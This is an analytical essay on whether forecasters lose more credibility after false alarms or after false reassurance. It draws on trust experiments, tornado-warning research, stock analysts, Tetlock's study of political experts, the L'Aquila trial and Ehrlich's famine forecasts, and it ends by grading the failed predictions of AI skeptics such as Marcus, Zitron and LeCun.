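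| Source that made the error | Loss of trust, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Public health agency** | 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.85 |
| **Counter-mainstream news site** | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| **Sports blog (two experiments)** | 0.84 | 0.41 to 1.27 |

The intervals overlap a lot, so the order is uncertain, although the health agency lost the least trust in every experiment. Familiarity may be part of the reason. The Food and Drug Administration lost 0.19 standard deviations and the CDC 0.13, while an unnamed state health department lost 0.63. People presumably already had firm opinions about the two national agencies, so one more story changed them little. A famous forecaster may likewise lose less trust after one failed prediction than an unknown forecaster would. But the experiment with the state department differed in other ways too. In particular, participants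 were told that all three sources shared their politics.

Most of these losses are larger than the 0.20 and 0.23 in the British experiment, but the figures measure different things. Dawson and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a source just after a story about its mistake, while the British researchers measured spending. In reviewing earlier work for *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out that what people say about their trust can differ considerably from how they behave. In the British experiment, people said they trusted both faulty systems less than the accurate one, but their stated trust was related to their offers only after a warning.

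In each of the American experiments, every source made the same error. The results therefore show that sources lose trust after a confident mistake, and perhaps that some lose more than others, but they do not show whether a false alarm reduces trust more than false reassurance does.

When one source made an error, no rival gained trust, and neither did any of the 18 or more other sources that participants rated, such as the *Washington Post*, Fox News and local churches. In the pooled results, when the counter-mainstream site was wrong, trust in the sports blog fell by 0.39 standard deviations and trust in the health agency by 0.18. These declines occurred in the two experiments with the invented chemical but not in the one about masks, where people probably already had settled views.

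If this applies to AI, each failed warning or failed reassurance might make people a little more doubtful of anyone who makes predictions about AI. It would not automatically make the other side more credible.

That could change if people come to see the two camps as political. In the mask experiment, participants who thought the CDC was politically motivated trusted it less (a correlation of −0.60) and trusted the counter-mainstream site more (0.43). But these are correlations, and people may call a source political because they already distrust it.

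A source can also gain credibility from a warning before anyone knows whether it is true. In five studies published in 2015, the psychologists Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren asked people which of two sources was more knowledgeable, when only one had mentioned a danger. People tended to choose the one that had, and bad news without a danger did not have the same effect. The studies did not measure the penalty for being wrong. But if warners start with more credibility than skeptics, they could lose more of it after an error and still be trusted more.

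### From forecasting systems to forecasters

Participants in the British experiment saw nine outcomes in about ten minutes, each within moments of the forecast. Forecasts about AI often take years to resolve, and by then most of the audience will have forgotten who made them. This delay should weaken the penalties for both false alarms and false reassurance, but it may weaken the penalty for false alarms more. After an AI disaster, journalists would look for the people who had said it could not happen, whereas there is no comparable news story when a warning expires.

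The outcomes were also beyond dispute, because the screen showed either "Season was extreme" or "Season was normal". Nobody could reply that the extreme season was merely late or that the outcome depended on the definition of "extreme". Even with real weather, where outcomes are fairly clear, studies of how people respond to hurricane and tornado warnings have not all found a cry-wolf effect.

Forecasting systems may lose more trust after a mistake than people do. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietvorst and others in which participants lost more trust after seeing an algorithm make a mistake than after seeing a human make the same one. The weather experiments might therefore overstate how much trust a human forecaster would lose. But nobody suspects a forecasting system of wanting attention or defending an employer, as they might suspect a person, and a listener who attributes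 a mistake to bad faith may penalize it much more.

People also choose whom to follow, whereas the computer assigned participants to a forecast system they had no reason to defend. Zitron's defenders, as Luu describes them, behave very differently from these participants. Random assignment lets an experiment show cause and effect, but it removes the loyalty that may protect a forecaster with a large audience.

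Another difference is what the experiments count as reassurance. An all-clear in the British experiment put the chance of an extreme season between 15% and 40%. That is more reassuring than silence, but much less reassuring than a skeptic's statement that people need not worry. Participants would probably have punished a system more heavily if it had told them they were safe and they had then lost everything.

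Finally, participants could lose money by believing either a false alarm or a false all-clear. Most people who read a warning about AI do not buy anything as a result, so a false alarm does them little harm beyond worry. Policymakers and companies can spend money in response to a warning, so the experiments may be a better guide to how they would react.

### A direct test

None of these experiments compares a failed warning about AI with a failed reassurance about it, though researchers could do so with a fairly simple design.

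Participants would read about a fictional AI researcher, with the same job and qualifications in every version. The event might be an attack in which criminals use AI to shut down a hospital network before a stated date. The experiment needs four groups:

| Group | The researcher's forecast | What participants then learn |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | 90% chance of an attack | No attack |
| **Comparison for the false alarm** | None | No attack |
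| **False reassurance** | 10% chance of an attack | Attack |
| **Comparison for the false reassurance** | None | Attack |

The two failed forecasts are equally wrong by the logarithmic score. The comparison groups are necessary because news of an attack would probably make people more receptive to later warnings from anyone. Without these groups, the experiment could not separate the effect of the attack from that of the researcher's mistake.

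To measure credibility, the experimenters could use the judge–advisor system, which Love and colleagues describe. A participant gives an estimate *A*, hears the advisor's recommendation *R*, and then gives a revised estimate *B*. The weight of the advice, (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*), is close to credibility in the strict sense. Someone who starts at 20%, hears the advisor say 60% and moves to 32% has given the advice a weight of 12/40, or 0.3, which is about average for such studies.

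Each participant would go through this procedure on two new questions about AI, one before learning whether the attack happened and one afterwards. The experimenters would calculate the penalty for the false alarm by taking the fall in weight in the first group and subtracting any fall in its comparison group, and would do the same for false reassurance. Measuring credibility beforehand also controls for any initial advantage that warners have. On the second question, half of the participants in each group should hear a warning and half a reassurance, since existing experiments disagree about whether an error reduces trust in the opposite signal.

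The experiment would need about 800 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two penalties, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 3,100 in each to detect a difference of 0.1. These numbers would double if the experimenters wanted separate answers for later warnings and later reassurances.

Further versions could change one feature at a time. The researcher might say "certain" or "impossible" instead of giving a probability, or respond to a failed prediction by claiming it was only early. The experimenters could also question the participants again after six months to see whether either penalty had faded.

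Loyalty is harder to create in a laboratory. To study it, researchers could recruit readers of well-known warners and skeptics, choose real forecasts with deadlines in the next few months, and measure how much weight readers give each forecaster's advice before and after the deadline. They could not control which forecasts failed, so they would have to follow many to collect enough failures from both camps.

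## What wrong forecasts cost in weather, finance, politics and science

Tornado warnings in the United States are among the best places outside the laboratory to look for a penalty, because the National Weather Service (NWS), which issues them, often makes both errors. About three in four of its tornado warnings are false alarms, and roughly three in ten tornadoes arrive without a warning, according to figures Lim, Liu and Egnoto gathered in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. If each correct warning covers one tornado, 100 tornadoes come with about 70 correct warnings, 210 false alarms and 30 misses, or seven false alarms for every miss.

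*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey that covered both errors. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Lim and colleagues summarize the survey as showing that false alarms and missed tornadoes both contributed to the loss of trust. This doesn't establish which error reduces trust more, and a comparison would have to account for how common each one is. False alarms were seven times as common as misses, so if both reduced trust by the same total amount, each miss would have reduced it seven times as much as each false alarm.

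People's trust in forecasters may also affect how accurate they think the forecasts are. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, draws on telephone interviews with 804 people after 17 episodes of severe weather between 2008 and 2010. Those who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of their county's official record. Ripberger and colleagues compared their own survey with the agency's archives and found that perceived accuracy depended partly on what had actually happened, but also on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics. So some of the apparent penalty for errors probably reflects distrust that people already had.

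### Whether false alarms keep people from taking shelter

Most of the other tornado studies cover only false alarms, and their findings on the cry-wolf effect conflict. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that prove false), even after they allowed for factors such as tornado strength and warning time. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

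Casualty figures do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. Within about a month of the storm, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. Based on the paper's coefficients, where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

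Lim and colleagues found no such fall in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states in 2016. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds that people had acted on a warning were 6% higher in one pair of surveys and 3% higher in the other, though both figures are compatible with no effect. The margins of error exclude a fall of more than about 6%, so small samples can't explain the conflict with the 18% fall in the telephone survey.

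A better explanation is that the telephone result is less certain than it looks. The 804 people lived in only 17 sampled areas, so the study had only 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, and other differences between those areas could have produced the result. Only 11% of the people sampled completed an interview. Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution. The casualty study compares many more places but has a similar weakness, since tornadoes that are hard to detect may produce both more false alarms and more deaths.

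The region may also matter. In the southeastern surveys, the average county false alarm ratio was about 88%, and about 30% of participants lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. People who hear that many false alarms may already discount warnings as much as they ever will. Participants were also recalling a past warning, which people may remember less reliably after several years than after a month.

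Studies of perceived false-alarm rates conflict even more directly. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) cites a survey of 640 undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra percentage point of perceived false alarms. In the southeastern surveys, the odds of protective action rose by about 0.8% per point. One possible reason is that people who take shelter are more likely to notice and remember when no tornado comes.

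### Errors that nobody announces

People largely fail to notice tornado false alarms. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of tornado warnings were officially false alarms. The southeastern participants estimated on average that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with the official record.

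The NWS does not tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, or why. A resident who hears a siren and sees no damage may assume that the tornado struck a few miles away. A tornado without a warning is much harder to overlook, at least for people whose homes it damages. People who rely on what they happen to notice will therefore undercount false alarms more than misses, which partly offsets the seven-to-one difference in their numbers.

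People who notice a false alarm differ on whether anyone is to blame. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. A few in the second group said that forecasters had lied. The same error can therefore hurt a source's reputation badly with one listener and hardly at all with another, depending on whether the listener thinks the warning was justified at the time.

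After false alarms, the southeastern participants mostly felt relieved and grateful, and they were no angrier than they were after warnings themselves. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. Some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. But more participants said they had ignored past warnings because they didn't think the storm was a threat (1,341) than because they didn't think the alert was accurate (459).

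People probably feel this kind of relief only when a false alarm causes little inconvenience. A false tornado warning keeps them indoors for an hour, and they learn the same day that the danger has passed. They also have no other source of tornado warnings, so they may keep responding to one they would abandon if they could.

### After an unannounced disaster

Missed tornadoes are seldom complete surprises. *Tornadoes Without Warning* (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tornado that struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023, displacing about 400 people but injuring nobody. The NWS issued no tornado warning, so the official statistics count it as a miss. But the NWS had issued a tornado watch nearly three hours earlier, meaning that conditions could produce a tornado, and a series of severe thunderstorm warnings. Forecasters could fairly answer that people had reason to be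 on their guard, a defense they would not have had if they had told people they were safe.

Most undetected tornadoes are weak or come at night, so the misses that the statistics do record tend to be the less harmful ones. For this reason too, surveys of tornado misses may understate the penalty for false reassurance about a large danger.

A disaster also makes people more afraid of the next one, which can hide the damage to the source. Sawada and colleagues built a mathematical model of flood warnings in which a community's preparedness depends on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warning system. In the main version,

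preparedness = ½ × memory + ½ × trust

An unannounced flood raises memory and lowers trust. If it adds 0.3 to memory and takes 0.1 from trust, preparedness rises by 0.1 even though the warning system failed. A false alarm only lowers trust. These effects are assumed rather than measured, but the model offers a second explanation for the British experiment in which missed events led people to pay more for protection. It also suggests that false alarms do the most harm where disasters are rare, because people there have few memories of them and must rely on trust.

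### Stock analysts and the employers who judge them

The National Weather Service keeps its role whatever the public thinks of it. Stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' profits, can lose their jobs or move to better ones, so their careers show how forecasting errors affect a forecaster's job. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), the economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They counted moves to more prestigious houses as promotions and moves to less prestigious ones as demotions.

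Accuracy helped analysts move up, but among equally accurate analysts, those who made higher forecasts than others did for the same companies were more likely to do so. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered shares their own employer had helped to sell. The same shift occurred across the industry during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

A forecast of high profits reassures shareholders, so these results suggest that the employers penalized false reassurance less than false alarm. The evidence is only indirect, because Hong and Kubik measured optimism against the consensus forecast rather than the profits the companies eventually made, and a forecast above the consensus can still be too low.

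The employer's incentives plausibly explain the bias. A brokerage house earned money when investors bought shares and when companies hired it to issue new ones, and a pessimistic analyst could put both sources of income at risk. The investors who lost money did not decide which analysts to promote. A forecaster's audience and the people who control their career can therefore penalize opposite errors.

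Experience also offers analysts some protection. In an earlier study with Amit Solomon, published in 2000, Hong and Kubik found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of forecasts that departed boldly from the consensus, even when they were no less accurate. An inexperienced analyst who is alone in raising a false alarm is therefore in a worse position than a veteran who does the same.

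Some analysts were eventually punished for reassuring investors. In 2003 Henry Blodget, a star internet analyst during the dot-com boom, accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry and paid $4 million to settle charges that he had recommended shares in public while disparaging them in private emails. He did not admit the charges. The regulators' case rested on the emails, which showed that his public and private opinions differed. An analyst who had sincerely believed in the same shares would have been much harder to punish. The ban ended Blodget's career as an analyst, but he kept an audience, later helping to found the news site Business Insider.

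### Political experts and their defenses

Employers considered accuracy, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock found little sign that the media did when choosing political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic trends for a living. They gave a probability to each possible outcome of questions such as whether a government would keep power or an economy would grow faster.

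On average, the experts in Tetlock's study did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Those whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate and more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. Fame may not have caused this, because journalists may have favored experts who were already worse forecasters. Tetlock found that experts who applied one big idea to everything forecast less accurately than those who drew on many, and a confident speaker with one big idea makes a better television guest. This style of thinking mattered more than whether an expert was on the left or right, or optimistic or pessimistic about the future.

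Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so no audience could penalize them for the forecasts he graded. The comparison shows that people who forecast badly got attention, but it doesn't show whether they kept it after the public saw them fail. It also combines false alarms with false reassurance.

He then asked experts about forecasts that had failed. Few concluded that their view of the world was wrong, and he sorted their explanations into seven defenses.

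| Defense | What the expert argues |
|---|---|
| **Unmet conditions** | The forecast assumed a policy or situation that never came about |
| **Outside shock** | Something unforeseeable intervened |
| **Almost right** | The predicted outcome very nearly happened |
| **Only the timing was off** | The predicted outcome is still coming |
| **Unpredictable politics** | Nobody can forecast such things |
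| **The right mistake** | The opposite error would have been worse |
| **Bad luck** | Improbable things sometimes happen |

The excuses experts give for wrong forecasts can be true. After the Soviet Union collapsed, experts who had expected Communist rule to last could point out that hardliners had attempted a coup in August 1991 and might have succeeded with better planning. But experts used such arguments much more readily when they had been wrong than when they had been right. They also tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so someone else needs to keep a record of their forecasts.

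The defenses work better for false alarms than for false reassurance. Forecasters can defend a warning by saying that only the timing was off, but they can't defend a reassurance that way once the event has happened. Some experts who had overestimated Soviet power said they had made "the right mistake" because underestimating it would have been more dangerous. People who gave false reassurance can seldom make that argument. They can say they were unlucky, but only if they had allowed for some chance of the event.

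If audiences accept these defenses, they probably penalize false alarms less than false reassurance. Tetlock recorded what the experts said but did not measure how many listeners believed them.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

A case of false reassurance before the earthquake of April 6, 2009, in the Italian city of L'Aquila ended in criminal court, but the first penalty there was for false alarms. Small tremors had been shaking the city for months, and Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. Before anyone knew whether a large earthquake was coming, officials reported him to the police for spreading alarm, and he had to remove his findings from the internet. An international commission of seismologists later concluded that at least two of his predictions had been false alarms, and it found no evidence that he had given the authorities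 a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

The government's commission on major risks met in the city on March 31. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, which is not an accepted reason to expect safety. When the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. The earthquake struck at night, six days later.

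The prosecution of De Bernardinis and six scientists depended on the reassurance they had given, not on the idea that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. Many families in the area customarily left the house after a tremor and stayed outdoors. Relatives testified that people who would normally have gone outside that night stayed in bed because of what the experts had said. In October 2012 the court sentenced all seven men to six years in prison. The convictions concerned 29 of the 309 deaths.

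An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later. Only De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public on television, remained convicted. Still, before their acquittal the scientists had spent about two years under manslaughter convictions, which is a heavier penalty than most forecasters ever face for being wrong.

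The BBC weather forecaster Michael Fish kept his job after reassuring viewers before a deadly storm, which is not the usual outcome. On October 15, 1987, he told viewers that a woman had called to ask about an approaching hurricane, and that they should not worry because there wasn't one. That night the worst storm in centuries hit southern England and killed 18 people in Britain. Fish has said that he was talking about a different storm, near Florida. Broadcasters replayed the clip for decades and it made him a national joke, but he apparently lost little public affection. He went on presenting the weather until he retired in 2004, the year he received an MBE, a British honor.

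### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation is the best-known example of a false alarm that did its author little harm. *The Population Bomb*, his 1968 bestseller, opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other places that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and world food production grew faster than the population.

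In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich's side chose five metals and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would rise over ten years as a growing population used up resources. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. The same year Ehrlich received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. John Holdren, who had helped choose the metals, became President Obama's science adviser in 2009.

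Losing the bet is only modest evidence against Ehrlich's judgment, since metal prices swing widely and he would have won over many other ten-year periods. His famine forecast is much stronger evidence, because he made it confidently, said when the famine would happen, and was publicly known for his views on the subject.

The record shows that a spectacular public error did not spread to Ehrlich's standing as a biologist, but his honors do not show that scientists forgave the forecast. He had done respected research on butterflies, on how plants and insects evolve together, and on how small populations survive, and the Crafoord Prize recognized work of that kind. A prize committee could think his famine predictions absurd and still vote for him. He might also have received more honors without the book.

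His platform is better evidence, because it depended on his views about population and the environment. He still appeared as an authority on them, including on the American program *60 Minutes* in January 2023. When critics brought up his old predictions after that broadcast, he replied that his work had passed peer review and that he had received almost every scientific honor. His credibility in one field thus protected him in another. In a 2009 article, he and his wife Anne offered a strong version of Tetlock's timing defense, suggesting that the most serious flaw of *The Population Bomb* might be that it was too optimistic.

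The alarm also did harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify coercive programs during the 1970s, and India's government sterilized millions of people in the middle of that decade, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich's book contributed to that fear, but so did many other writers and institutions, and no victim could show that the book had caused their operation.

### When the penalty is heavy

These cases are famous partly because their outcomes were surprising, so they can't show how often audiences penalize false reassurance or false alarms. They do help distinguish the conditions that accompany a heavy penalty.

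Identifiable victims matter most when somebody can connect them to the forecast. The English storm killed people whose names were known, but Fish's critics could not easily point to anyone who had died because of his remark. At L'Aquila, relatives could describe what a particular person usually did after a tremor and why that person acted differently that night. False reassurance before a disaster can leave witnesses like these. The victims of false alarms are harder to find, since their losses are usually smaller and more widely shared. India's sterilizations had many causes, which also makes it harder to connect their victims to a forecast.

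When a forecaster has an official duty, someone else has the right to penalize them. De Bernardinis was subject to criminal law as a public servant, and Blodget to the rules of a regulated profession. Ehrlich was a tenured professor, and nobody had the job of checking his famine forecasts. But an official duty can also protect forecasters if the public accepts that errors come with the work. Three in four NWS tornado warnings are false alarms, and the agency continues to issue warnings partly because its forecasters are expected to warn before they are sure.

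Dated claims are easier to prove wrong, but a date alone did Ehrlich little harm. The only automatic penalty was the check to Simon, because the two sides had agreed in advance on the prices, the deadline and the payment. Tornado warnings also specify a place and an expiry time, but most of the public has no idea how many fail.

An audience can act on a failed forecast when others have kept a record of it, but that record has to reach someone with a reason to care and the power to act. Blodget's emails, the L'Aquila interview and Fish's broadcast all survived in a form that the forecasters could not revise. The NWS also keeps careful records, but few residents consult them.

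## AI skeptics' failed predictions and what they cost

AI skeptics face few of the conditions that led to heavy penalties in other fields. None of the best-known skeptics has an official duty to forecast, and hardly anyone could name a person who was harmed by believing them. But their exact words are on record in podcasts, magazines and newsletters, so anyone can check which predictions failed and then look for signs that a failure hurt the skeptic who made the prediction.

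### Eight claims and their outcomes

The claims in the table come from Marcus, Zitron, a team of Apple researchers, Reuters, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. People quote these claims because they are striking, so the table can't show how often skeptics are wrong.

| Claim | Exact words | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LeCun, January 2022:** no model can learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | "it's never going to learn about this" | Ask a language model | Failed by 2023 |
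| **Marcus, March 2022:** deep learning is near its limits | "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" | Whether the next models are much better | Failed in the short term; later turns on "scaling" |
| **Marcus, March 2024:** models will still make things up at the end of the year | "No robust solution to hallucinations" | Whether they do | Held |
| **Zitron, summer 2024:** generative AI is peaking | "It cannot do much more than it is currently doing" | Whether later models can do much more | Failed |
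| **Reuters, November 2024:** results from scaling up the first phase of training have stopped improving much | "have plateaued" | Whether more of that training brings large gains | Largely held in 2025; turns on "scaling" |
| **Zitron, 2025:** Gemini will not reach 500 million users | "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired" | Users at the end of the year | Failed (750 million) |
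| **Apple researchers, June 2025:** reasoning models break down on hard puzzles | "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" | Puzzles of increasing size | Held for most of the puzzles; turns on "reason" |
| **Marcus, November 2026:** the AI bubble has burst | "The Generative AI bubble may finally have popped" | None stated | Unresolved |

LeCun's claim is the simplest to judge. He said in a podcast interview that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but he believed no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By spring 2023, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. They may have learned the answer from people discussing his example, but they could also handle variations on it. LeCun still believes that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works, and one example can't settle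 that broader claim.

Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, uses large neural networks. The headline was blunter than the text, which said only that the limits of scaling, or improving these networks by adding data and computing power, "may" already be near. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a post from December 2024, Marcus described the years from 2019 until GPT-4 finished training in 2022 as a period of reliable, rapid progress, and put the slowdown after that. GPT-4 finished training some months after the *Nautilus* article appeared, so by his own later account, progress was still rapid at the time of the article.

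Much of the argument over Marcus is about whether he was describing individual errors or a whole class of them. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier models were quickly fixed in new ones. Marcus answered that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but the underlying problem remained. Two years later, Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024) quoted him as saying that language models still had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, even though they could now answer the particular questions he had published in 2020.

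Marcus may well be right that a model can pass the published examples without having learned the general skill. But a critic who can always move on to a new example never has to admit an error. He could have made the claim testable by saying in advance how to draw new examples and what share a model would have to get right.

### What counts as scaling, and what counts as reasoning

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from bigger models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from more pre-training had leveled off. Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Marcus took the reports as vindication. He added that Google's new Gemini 2 had scored 35.1 on a test called LiveBench, compared with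 34.3 for Gemini 1.5.

On December 20 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. It scored far higher than earlier models on difficult mathematics and programming tests. This result didn't contradict Sutskever's observation, because OpenAI had found a different way to use computing power. But anyone who had concluded from the November reports that AI would stop improving was wrong. According to *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an article about Zitron in The Argument, almost every measure showed much faster progress from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before, and the cost of GPT-4's level of ability fell by a factor of about a thousand.

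Skeptics reply that scaling alone did not deliver what its champions had promised. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 article of his whose title calls it AI's most underreported story that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That is a fair answer to people who said larger models alone would soon reach AGI, but not to those who predicted only that models would keep improving. The reply also doesn't make the 2022 headline right, because o3 and its successors are still deep learning.

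Marcus has recommended for decades that developers combine neural networks with conventional programs that follow explicit rules. Coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes, arguably do something like this. YesPress, a promotional page, quotes him as calling one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, the "single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in April 2026. The success of such agents counts as a correct prediction for him if they are examples of his approach, but as a failed one if they are deep learning.

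The word "reason" causes a similar problem with Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the researchers told them the method. Critics replied that the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, more than a model had room to write out. They also found that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

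The collapse did occur in the models Apple tested, except on the impossible puzzles. Whether it means they can't reason depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake and without writing a program. Most people would fail that test too. A month later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. These results refuted anyone who had cited the paper as proof that such models could not handle hard mathematics, but not the paper itself, which made no prediction about this.

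Zitron hedged less. The forum user simianwords, who collects his predictions, quotes him as writing in 2024 that the technology could only improve "in a linear fashion". According to Luu, the reasoning behind such claims was that models would keep making things up as often as they already did and that companies would run out of text to train them on. Luu answers that programmers could already reduce the first problem by running a model's code repeatedly until it passed its tests, and that companies could get around the second by generating new training material.

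### The bubble

Zitron's financial warnings are alarms, and this section includes them only because they come from the same forecaster. He asked in March 2024 whether AI had peaked, and The Argument links to six later pieces in which he said the bubble was about to burst. For two and a half years these warnings looked like false alarms.

Investors sold AI shares heavily on November 5, 2026 (AP, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Marcus said the same day that the bubble might have popped. Later that month, The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported that the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks, and quoted an analyst who said the bubble had "already deflated". Shares rallied on November 23, but the stock market was still $5 trillion below its peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the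 big questions'*, 2026). AI shares fell again two days later (Bomey, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, 2026).

The bubble predictions therefore cannot fairly be counted as failed, but they have not clearly succeeded either. The Nasdaq index, which contains most of the large technology companies, had lost only its gains since January and was still far above its March 2024 level. Anthropic raised $91 billion on the stock market in the same week the index had one of its worst days.

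It is also unclear whether the skeptics were right about the cause. Analysts blamed debt and doubtful profits, as skeptics had, but also the midterm elections and the sudden resignation of chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned to his job on November 23. Marcus wrote that none of the Huang affair had been on his "bingo card". To earn credit for predicting the fall, a forecaster would have had to name an index, a size and a deadline beforehand.

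### Grading whole records

Three people have tried to grade a skeptic's predictions more systematically, and their results depend heavily on which claims they counted.

Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used language models to extract 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022, and to grade each claim against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Among the claims the models could check, Marcus was right more often than wrong. The newsletter began two months after the *Nautilus* article, so the sample leaves out his original claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, although he has repeated it often since.

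Accuracy varied considerably by topic. Before the fall in share prices, Goldblatt said in an online discussion copied by frontpage that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations but contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did worst, and Marcus made them more often as the evidence against them grew.

Goldblatt published the whole dataset and invited people to check it, and they soon found problems. The main figures come from Anthropic's model Claude, which graded the claims on its own judgment without recording its reasons or sources. OpenAI's ChatGPT separately and more cautiously checked the claims against the AI companies' own documents. No human verified the grades. Goldblatt acknowledged that language models were grading claims about language models and said he had no good answer to that.

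A more serious problem is that many of the claims are too easy. One claim graded as supported is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Good and bad forecasters would both say this, so a consistent listener would learn nothing about Marcus from it. Someone who made 90 such claims and got 10 important predictions wrong would score 90%.

The second grading covers only seven predictions, all for 2024. Marcus said he had got all seven right and asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7. They agreed that companies had cut their prices and that nobody had solved hallucinations. But Marcus had expected between seven and ten models at GPT-4's level, and Habryka counted more than 20.

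Marcus and Habryka disagreed most about "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Marcus complained that he deserved credit for making a risky prediction. He had a point, because in January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of a release that year at 76%. Habryka scored the prediction as false because the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and he considered them the biggest advance in years. Marcus had meant the words in brackets as his test, while Habryka treated them as an illustration. Another prediction, "modest lasting corporate adoption", could mean either that adoption would be modest or that little of it would last, and wording this loose can leave two honest graders several points apart.

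Luu judges Zitron more harshly, finding that nearly all of his resolved predictions were wrong, usually for bad reasons as well. A Reddit post attacking Zitron's record had made Luu wonder whether its author had picked the worst examples. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without requesting right or wrong ones, read the posts it linked to, and discarded some of its readings as mistaken. He also dropped predictions that nobody could test or that were bound to come true.

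Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", based on an outside estimate of how many people used Facebook. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

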